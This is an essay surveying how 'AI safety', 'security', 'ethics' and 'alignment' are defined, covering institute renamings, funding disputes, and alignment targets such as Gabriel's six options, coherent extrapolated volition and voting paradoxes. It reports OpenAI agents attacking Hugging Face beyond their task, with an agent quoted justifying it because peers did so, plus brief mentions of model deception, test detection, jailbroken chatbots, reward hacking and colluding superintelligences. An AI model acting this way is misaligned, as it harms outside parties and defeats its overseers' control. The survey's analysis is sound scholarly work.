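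That seems right, but alignment researchers are not as naive about specifications as the argument suggests. Russell's 2014 warning about incomplete formulas concerned much the same kind of machine that Khlaaf fears. Russell wanted to give it better goals, while Khlaaf wants engineers to look for hazards whatever its goals are. These approaches are compatible, and an airline would want the maker of an autopilot to use both.

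In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) extends the objection from single systems to whole societies. One of his examples is software that directs police patrols. When more officers patrol a district, they observe more crime there, and the software learns from their reports and sends still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed that this loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

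In Großmann's other cases, each piece of help is harmless on its own. In one, a small group of hackers is about to give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI makes the break-in feasible by explaining the architecture, interpreting some logs and adapting existing code, all of which it might properly do for an honest programmer. In another, people use AI to write comments on a proposed regulation. Each comment is legitimate, but the office that has to read them expected hundreds and gets far more than its staff can handle.

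Groups of AIs add a further difficulty. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that combining aligned parts does not guarantee an aligned whole. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues on agents built from models that had learned to follow the constitution of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a written statement of how it should behave. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that the studies he cites use different notions of alignment, and that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore show that present safety training may not hold when agents work together, which is a narrower claim than his.

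Scale also matters, because a model that fails in one conversation in a million will fail a thousand times a day if it has a billion conversations a day.

One could object that Großmann expects alignment to solve problems it isn't meant to solve, much as brakes aren't meant to prevent traffic jams. Carlsmith, for one, says openly that solving the alignment problem would not guarantee a good future. But others write as if a solution would be enough. Großmann quotes MIRI's 2026 position that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which implies that development could then resume. He thinks waiting for a solution may delay measures that people need now, such as making public institutions harder to overwhelm.

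Großmann rejects counting every harmful result as misalignment. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have done well by everything its makers knew and wanted. If transformers later cause a disaster, a definition based on results would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. The claim that aligned AI is safe would then be true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

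### Accidents and attacks

"Security" adds to the confusion because it has at least three meanings in these debates. Lin and colleagues distinguish it from safety by intention. AI safety concerns unintended harm, and AI security concerns deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. They compare this to sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal that noise on the line has garbled it. But an enemy can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key to detect tampering. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a medical AI can keep its data secure but give biased advice.

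Khlaaf uses "safety" to mean protecting the world from harm by a system, and "security" to mean protecting the system from outside harm.

The two tests often agree, but not always. Suppose a would-be terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it explains. Khlaaf would call this a safety failure, because the system causes harm to the world around it. Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure if the terrorist tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. If the terrorist simply asked, their definitions don't make clear which it is, and they admit that misuse often falls between safety and security. A government minister would call it a security matter because it threatens national security.

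The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is harder still to classify. A break-in is the standard case of a security failure, but no malicious person had ordered this one. Großmann quotes one of the agents, which noted that attacking an outside company was beyond what its task intended, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because they see such objectives as unintended flaws. That classification suits mere malfunctions, but it works less well here, where the nearest thing to an intention to attack was in the software itself.

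### The quarrel with AI ethics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Another group of researchers, who also wanted to protect people from AI, responded angrily that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harm the industry was already doing.

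*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) uses this episode to introduce the stereotypes of two hostile camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and then argues against them, starting with the labels. It argues that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it puts at risk. It also objects to using "ethics" for only one camp, because a duty to protect future generations is an ethical idea too. "Short-term" can sound like a reproach, and it is inaccurate because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" is flattering to those who use it, and may also be wrong if AI becomes dangerous soon.

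They criticize "alignment" most strongly. The word can be a euphemism, as when a person loses a job or a loan to a biased decision and someone calls it a "misalignment". It also wrongly suggests two well-defined edges that only need pushing together. People's wishes conflict, and someone who has had little all their life may have learned to want little, so giving them what they ask for doesn't serve them well.

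Ethics researchers accuse the alignment camp of hype, of drawing its members from a narrow and privileged group, and in some cases of holding a corrupt ideology with roots in eugenics. Alignment researchers answer that their critics often insult them instead of arguing, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". They also think that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring the risk of uncontrollable AI may be pointless.

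Roytburg and Miller reduce the dispute to two arguments. Ethics researchers say work on improbable catastrophes uses talent, money and attention needed by people who are suffering now, so justice is always deferred. Engineers say calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to act on because they don't specify what to change in a model.

Bristow and colleagues find that a disagreement about facts underlies this. People in the alignment camp expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond all human control, while people in the ethics camp thought the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. The Hugging Face attack makes it much harder to dismiss AI agents that knowingly exceed their instructions as a fantasy, though it doesn't show that agents beyond all human control are coming. The camps also differ in values, so they could spend a budget differently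 even if they agreed on every probability. The alignment camp leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the ethics camp leans towards protecting those who now bear most of the burden.

Even so, Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust the technology companies, want stronger regulation and often support the same proposals. Many people fit neither stereotype, because they also disagree about many other questions, such as whether models should be open for anyone to download and whether the companies' power is undemocratic.

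#### How far apart are they?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both.

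They then looked at who had written papers together. They did not use citations, so the study can't show whether the two groups read each other's work. Of the collaborations they counted among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either field's because a collaboration between the fields counts against both fields' figures but only once in the overall one.

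Those three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. The 83.1% therefore covers only collaborations between specialists. It is still high, since pairing those specialists at random would give about half. But it is not the share of all collaboration in the field that stays on one side, because 51% of the 4,564 people with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists.

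The mixed group may be smaller than it looks. A single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list includes general phrases such as "autonomous systems". Someone who has written ten papers on fairness and mentioned autonomous systems once would count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the two fields are connected mainly through a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network, and only a little from the divide between safety and ethics. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% of those left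 were on none of the chains, but the same thing happened with shuffled labels.

Distance in the co-authorship network is better evidence of a gap. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The separation is real but moderate. The study omits journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, where much of the work on existential risk appears, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

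### Governments rename the institutes

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. He also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse.

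Officials and critics disagreed about whether the institute's work had changed along with its name. In a written statement issued the same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that the name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Critics did not believe this. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, among those alarmed. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence.

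Both sides overlooked the warning at the end of Kyle's letter, which matters more to people like Krueger. Citing the first International AI Safety Report, Kyle wrote that danger may come from "the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. Although the institute dropped the word "safety", it kept the concern for which the existential-risk community had adopted the word, and the renaming ruled out only the part that ethics researchers cared about.

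The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The department also asked it to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

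In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. That seems fair for the testing of weapons risks. But the statement never mentions loss of control, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that people want to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it. More risks can also meet that standard as evidence arrives. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year, when models began to show early signs of deception and of detecting when someone was testing them.

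Bengio was speaking as chair of the second International AI Safety Report, which kept the word "safety" and used it very broadly. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, according to the report team's announcement of 3 February (International AI Safety Report, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes its subject as the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. It covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also deepfakes, manipulation, lost jobs and "AI psychosis", as Transformer reports. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) also lists human autonomy and the environment.

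Roytburg and Miller had complained that landmark reports of this kind, including the first edition, largely neglected bias and fairness. The second edition does cover a good deal of present harm. Its release points out that AI-generated sexual images made without consent disproportionately affect women and girls. Bengio thinks the public still pays too little attention to issues of power, such as the use of AI to entrench a monopoly or keep a politician in office.

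The table compares how these users of "safety" and "security" would treat three cases.

| Who is speaking | Biased hiring software | Weapons advice for a terrorist | An AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety, as Krueger uses it | Outside | Inside only if the weapon could threaten humanity | Inside |
| Khlaaf | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety | Security if the terrorist defeated the safeguards, otherwise unclear | Safety |
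| UK AI Security Institute | Outside, left to others in the department | Inside | Inside |
| CAISI, as announced | Not mentioned | Inside | Not mentioned |
| International AI Safety Report | Neglected in the first edition, by Roytburg and Miller's account | Inside | Inside |

### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump went further and renamed the technology itself. His executive order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", and not to acknowledge the old terms where the order applies. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times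 gives a more practical reason, that Americans had turned against AI over jobs and electricity bills.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that this covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A system does not have to meet a higher standard to get the new name, so even a spam filter qualifies. Trump also gave an adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to pass into law.

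This is a nuisance for people who fear superintelligence in the older sense of AI far beyond the best human minds. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, a ban would also cover the spam filter, and an official who reports that "Super Intelligence" is safe and popular may be referring only to that kind of tool. The change of name could also make it seem that the more powerful kind of AI has already arrived without much trouble.

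So far the order has mostly led to inconsistent usage. Giella found that the State Department's page on its supply-chain programme opens with "Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, and to reserve the new term for advanced models close to deserving it. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

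### Does money set the definitions?

Critics often say that donors, rather than arguments, determined what "AI safety" means. In the version Bristow and colleagues report, work on existential risk draws money and talent away from work on present harm. These critics also say that the alignment camp is better organised, that it recruits students, gets sympathisers into influential positions and persuades governments to see AI in its terms, and that the companies responsible for present harm benefit from the distraction. Bristow and colleagues note that some in the alignment camp deny that the imbalance exists.

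The charge combines two claims. The first is that money affects which problems people work on, which is hardly in doubt, since Dustin Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving pay for much of the research on existential risk. The second, stronger claim is that money changes what the words mean. That would be true only if a meaning shifted because a funder wanted it to.

The renamed institutes are the best evidence for the stronger claim. In both countries, the people in charge of the institute changed its name and announced what it would and would not cover. But a minister has more direct power over a government institute than a donor has over a university department. And if Kyle and Hogarth are right, the British institute's work already had that scope before the name changed.

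Companies also have a motive to define safety as alignment, because they can satisfy that definition by improving their products. Khlaaf argues that treating alignment as safety has let the builders of AI "abdicate safety", since they can point to a model that does what they intended and skip assessing whom it might hurt. Roytburg and Miller mention a related criticism, "safetywashing", of using benchmark scores as stand-ins for moral standards. But having a motive doesn't show that companies chose the definition for that reason, because a team that trains chatbots might easily come to call its work "alignment".

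Several of the main definitions grew out of arguments about the problem, which counts against the stronger claim. Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI in 2001, long before there was a large industry to please. Christiano gave his reasons for narrowing "alignment" to the machine's intentions, and readers can judge them for themselves. In Krueger's account of 2015, people broadened "safety" to gain respectability. Respectability helps with raising money, but Krueger doesn't say that a funder asked for it.

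The near-equal numbers of safety and ethics papers are only weak evidence against the charge. Safety research would probably have outgrown ethics research if it had received a great deal of existential-risk money. But Roytburg and Miller included two conferences devoted to ethics and society, and many of their safety papers describe work that no one would fund in order to prevent extinction.

Timing would be better evidence. The critics would have a strong case if researchers adopted a funder's definition only after winning a grant, and dropped it when the funder's next call for proposals used another. If the researchers had used the definition first and the funder copied it, the money only helped an existing view to spread. Records of what funders reject would also help. A donor who turns down a good study of biased hiring software because it "isn't alignment" has enforced a definition,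 even if the applicant defines the word differently.

Researchers could test the effect of the British renaming by counting the institute's studies of bias and other social harms before and after February 2025. A sharp fall would support the critics. If there were few to begin with, Kyle was telling the truth about the institute's priorities, and the word "safety" had led ethics researchers to expect work the institute was never going to do.

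## Whose values a superintelligence should serve

Making a powerful AI behave well requires choosing a standard for its behaviour and getting the AI to keep to it. Some engineers hope to build a machine that will accept whatever values people give it, and to leave the choice of values until last. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) calls this hope the "simple thesis" and doubts it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system learns by trial and error to earn as high a score as it can. This method suits utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce as much happiness as possible, better than a theory of rights, which forbids some acts however much good they would do. A training method may therefore favour some moral theories before anyone has chosen one.

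A machine cannot learn the right values just by studying people. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, points out that someone has to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to leave out sociopaths. People can also be wrong about what they ought to do, so even a perfect record of their choices would not show which values are right.

### Six possible targets

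Suppose Anna tells an AI assistant to get her ready for a marathon in June. Gabriel lists six things the assistant could aim at, beginning with her instructions. If it follows those to the letter, it may get her to the starting line with injured knees, much as King Midas suffered from getting the golden touch he asked for. An AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners had the same fault. It kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

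An AI that follows Anna's intentions must take into account that she also wants to avoid injuring her knees or losing her job. This requires a good understanding of language and of the society she lives in. But Anna may intend something foolish, or intend to force a rival out of the race. A machine that works much faster than people will also have to make choices she has formed no intentions about.

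The AI could instead look at what Anna does. Economists call the preferences people show through their behaviour "revealed preferences", and on most evenings Anna reveals a preference for pizza over running. Such data are easy to collect, and companies often use them to give people more of what they click on. But the same behaviour fits many different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even preferring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd one that a person consistently chooses what they want least. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people want in rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

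The moral objections to satisfying people's preferences are more serious. Addiction and ignorance lead people to want things that harm them. People also have wishes about others' private lives, and some of their wishes are malicious. Bristow and colleagues noted that hardship can also teach people to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that, for reasons like these, revealed preferences are not enough.

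The AI could instead aim at what Anna would want if she were rational and well informed. If she knew she had a stress fracture, she would put off the race. The AI would then have to correct her actual wishes, and somebody would have to design the correction. Even a perfect correction might not remove cruel wishes, since, as David Hume argued, a person can know all the facts, reason faultlessly, and still want to do harm. Kant and others have held that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but philosophers don't agree on which goals it rules out.

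The AI could aim at Anna's interests, meaning what is in fact good for her. Most people accept that these include health, safety, education, friendship and some control over her life, and an AI with this aim would not help her injure herself. But stealing might be in Anna's interest, and punishing an innocent man might be in a town's interest if it would prevent a riot. This aim also leaves open whose interests count, including whether those of animals and people not yet born do.

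Gabriel chooses the sixth target, values, which means the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, the AI might follow Anna's instructions unless doing so would hurt someone else. People don't have to settle whether moral facts exist, because in practice an AI can only follow people's beliefs about them. But those beliefs differ, so people still need to decide which principles to use and who may choose them.

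### Why preferences make a poor target

Most research has stayed with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that the majority never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably exaggerates this tendency, because they drew it from papers that cite four influential studies, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles.

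Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the field mistakenly treats preferences as the goal, when they are evidence of what people value. One model they criticize is Boltzmann rationality, the usual mathematical model of human choice. In this model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value they can expect from the option and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. Suppose going to bed is worth one unit more to a viewer than watching another episode. The viewer chooses at random when β is 0, goes to bed 73% of the time when β is 1, and does so 95% of the time when β is 3.

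The model allows only for random mistakes. If a viewer watches another episode on four nights out of five, the model implies that they value it more than sleep, and that an AI which keeps them watching benefits them. But people also make systematic mistakes. They fear losses more than they welcome equal gains, and they misjudge small probabilities. A better model of these habits would help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the more basic problem is that people often have no settled ranking of their options for a model to discover.

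Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent at home may find neither option better, without finding them equal. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because the scores must rank one above the other or make them equal. Scores work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade price against quality, but they are a poor guide to running someone's life. People also change what they want over the years, sometimes on purpose, as when they take up an art in order to learn to like it. An AI that tries to satisfy a person's wishes over a long period may be able to do so more easily by changing the wishes than by changing the world to meet them.

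Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want each AI to meet standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it doesn't know everything its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request, and it may refuse to help a user hurt other people.

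The people an AI affects would negotiate its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour building it, but a fair agreement might give the stories' owners a veto. Similarly, if most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't notice antisemitic tropes, they will teach it to treat the tropes as harmless. It may be better to ask Jewish people about them.

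When the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a contract, but for deep disagreements it raises the same difficulty as informed preferences, because someone must decide what the imaginary negotiators know and how they reason.

They mostly reject the idea that a single superintelligence should serve everyone's combined wishes. They argue that planning the world from one centre would take an impossible amount of computation, that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that the planner's makers would probably end up imposing their own values on everyone. They hope instead for many AIs with different jobs, under rules that protect outsiders. Pessimists doubt that this arrangement would last, much as they doubt Barnett's hopes for trade between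 humans and AIs. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

### What companies do now

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that companies already train their models towards role standards, although the companies describe this as learning human preferences. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than whether they would enjoy it. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", the model criticises its own answers, revises them and learns from the revisions. OpenAI's counterpart to Claude's constitution is its Model Spec, and in both cases the company has the final say.

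Smart and colleagues complain that many researchers adopt ready-made values, such as the "helpful, honest and harmless" of a 2021 Anthropic paper, and seldom check whether their models live up to them. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give the public access to its archives because the company said the models were aligned with values, a claim no independent body had evaluated. AI systems are also replacing people in rating models' answers, which leaves the public fewer chances to object.

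Some researchers have asked groups of people instead. Huang and colleagues built a "collective" version of constitutional AI on principles that a group supplied, and Bakker and colleagues trained language models to find agreement among people with different preferences. It isn't obvious what to ask people for. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises projects that gather general comments and describes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. If Anna joins a running club because she wants friends, friendship is the value and the club is only a means to it. A researcher can ask her about that choice more easily than about "values" in general, and she may share her criterion with someone who would never go running.

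### Principles that strangers could accept

Gabriel thinks that even someone who had discovered the true morality should not build it into a powerful AI, because reasonable people would still disagree and the AI would impose one doctrine on all of them. He instead draws on political philosophy for three fair ways to choose principles.

People could start from what they already agree on. Believers and atheists may both oppose torture, for different reasons, and human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give little guidance on what an AI should try to achieve. A 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that people used these words to mean different things. Companies had written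 more of the documents than any other kind of author, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented.

Another approach is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own religion, wealth or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel expects them to choose safe AI, and perhaps AI that does most for the world's poorest. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, because even behind the veil they would know they were people with lives of their own to lead.

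That last assumption matters a good deal in the dispute over successors. Someone who thinks that AIs may have lives of their own could ask for a veil that also hides whether the chooser is a human or a machine. A chooser behind it would still want protection against cruelty, but would have less reason to insist that humans stay in charge. We can't use Gabriel's veil to decide which of the two is fair, since everyone behind it is already human.

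His remaining approach is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule. Yudkowsky had proposed an unusual version of this 16 years earlier.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should extrapolate the "volition" of all humanity and act on the result. A person's volition includes what they would choose if they knew the facts, and extrapolating it means working it out. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that a friend who hands Fred box A is not really helping, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

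It would begin with everyone alive, which in 2004 meant about six billion people. The programmers would count for no more than anyone else. The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more and could think faster and better.

The AI would also consider who people wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI can see that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, the killing would horrify him, so it isn't part of his volition. Finally, the AI would model people as growing up together, arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms a moral outlook alone.

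Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction of this kind can be unreliable. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. "Spread" is how much the result depends on chance or on things the AI can't compute. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one.

People's volitions will often conflict, and the AI would weigh how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people share it. A weak and muddled wish of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear wish of 10%. Preventing something should also take much less agreement than bringing it about. If our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes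 don't converge, it should leave the options open. If there is too much disorder everywhere, it should shut itself down safely.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules for handling conflict. He had come to worry that a built-in need for compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the system with something better. He meant the system only as a starting point, and its first job would be to find out what people wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a set of new laws of nature, or nothing.

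The scheme is attractive because it doesn't lock in the morality of whoever builds the machine. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask what they would want if they understood more. Yudkowsky tested his plan by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda members to do if they were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He concluded that he shouldn't program in his own beliefs, since he wouldn't want them to program in theirs.

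He didn't want people to speculate about what the machine would decide, because he thought speculating would distract them from the engineering. Members of his mailing list had to donate $10 to his institute to argue about the machine's decisions for 48 hours, or $1,000 to do so until superintelligence arrived.

### Objections to the scheme

Extrapolation may not produce a single result. Someone who reads the case for animal rights and then works on a farm may end up with different views from someone who does these things in the opposite order. Yudkowsky writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different results, each of which looks best by its own standard. If so, the programmers would have a huge influence on the future, even if they had tried hard not to.

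How far the AI extrapolates matters especially for the survival of the species. Some transhumanists wish they were not human. If the AI extrapolates them towards the people they wish they were, it may arrive at minds with no attachment to *Homo sapiens*, and would then be asking posthumans whether to create posthumans. A shorter extrapolation would stay closer to what people say now but preserve more of their prejudices. Yudkowsky's measure of distance describes this trade-off but doesn't determine how far to extrapolate.

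The majority might also turn out to be bad. Yudkowsky considered a humanity in which 80% would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The victims would not exist yet, so they would have no say, and the other 20% would be outvoted. One reader objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He was willing to let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off, but not alter it.

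Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who had contributed to the project, and their extrapolated selves could veto the result for everyone. After a veto, the AI would try again without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This might well prevent a horror, but it gives the contributors a power nobody else has, which the scheme was meant to avoid. The rest of humanity would have to trust the contributors' extrapolated selves to veto only real horrors.

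A detailed enough model of a person might itself be conscious, in which case the AI would be creating billions of people to consult them. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher models would be enough, but feared that they would bias the answer.

Yudkowsky still regards the scheme as an ideal, but no longer as something to attempt first. Arbital explains that even the phrase "know more" is complicated and loaded with values, and that an AI on an open-ended mission is much harder to make safe than one with a limited task. *AGI Ruin* goes further and argues that nobody could teach an AI anything so strange and complicated on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares call the whole topic a distraction at present in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear that politicians who argue over what a superintelligence should do will come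 to see it as a prize and race to build it.

They have a point about racing, but people who intend to build superintelligence are already choosing what it should do. If members of the public stay out of the argument, the builders will make that choice without them.

### A vote on the future

Suppose 100 people must choose among three futures: AI remains a tool under human control, humans merge with it, or it succeeds them. They rank the options as follows.

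| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tool | Merging | Successor |
| 35 | Merging | Successor | Tool |
| 25 | Successor | Tool | Merging |

Tool AI beats merging by 65 votes to 35, and merging beats the successor by 75 to 25, but the successor beats tool AI by 60 to 40. Each voter ranks the three options consistently, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in the eighteenth century.

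If the voters take the options two at a time, whoever sets the order can decide which one wins. If they start with tool AI and merging, merging is eliminated and the successor then wins. If they start with merging and the successor, tool AI wins. If they start with tool AI and the successor, merging wins.

Other rules avoid the circle but produce different winners. Tool AI wins if only first choices count, with 40. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, puts merging ahead with 110 points to tool AI's 105 and the successor's 85. But if the successor is removed as an option, tool AI beats merging by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable.

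Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of training chatbots on many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count. A company that trained a model this way on these 100 people's comparisons would therefore teach it to prefer merging, perhaps without realising that the training method acts as a voting rule.

The AI might avoid the problem by considering how strongly people feel. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, it has to add up people's "utilities", numbers that show how much each outcome is worth to them, after multiplying each person's by a fixed weight. The assumptions are that everyone, including the AI, follows the standard rules of rational choice and holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does.

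Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0. If everyone's second choice is worth 0.5, merging wins, as in the Borda count. But the 40 people who want tool AI might hate merging almost as much as being replaced, and value it at 0.2. The 35 who want to merge might be nearly as happy with a successor, at 0.9, and the 25 who want a successor might value tool AI at only 0.1. The successor would then win with 56.5 points, against 43 for merging and 42.5 for tool AI, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The result also depends on counting everyone's best and worst outcomes as equally far apart, which is a moral decision that doesn't follow from Harsanyi's proof.

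Bargaining can also give a small group too much power. Suppose that if people can't agree, one person chosen at random will decide everything, and that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If the other 99% value a good future at 1, hell at −100 and an empty future at 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would do slightly better to give the 1% everything else they asked for in exchange for not creating hell, even if that left an empty future. Thomas Cederborg identified this flaw in one version of the scheme for extrapolating humanity's wishes. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, perhaps including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the system.

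A machine that followed Yudkowsky's plan would first work out whether the 100 people would still disagree if they understood more. If they would, Arbital says that the machine should not intervene, just as it would let people choose their own pizza toppings. That is much harder here, because people can eat different pizzas at the same table, but AI can't be humanity's successor for 25 people and remain under human control for everyone else.

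### Voters that can be copied

Now 100 digital minds join the vote, and all rank the successor first, merging second and tool AI last. The circle disappears because the successor beats merging by 125 to 75 and tool AI by 160 to 40. It also wins on first choices and by the Borda count.

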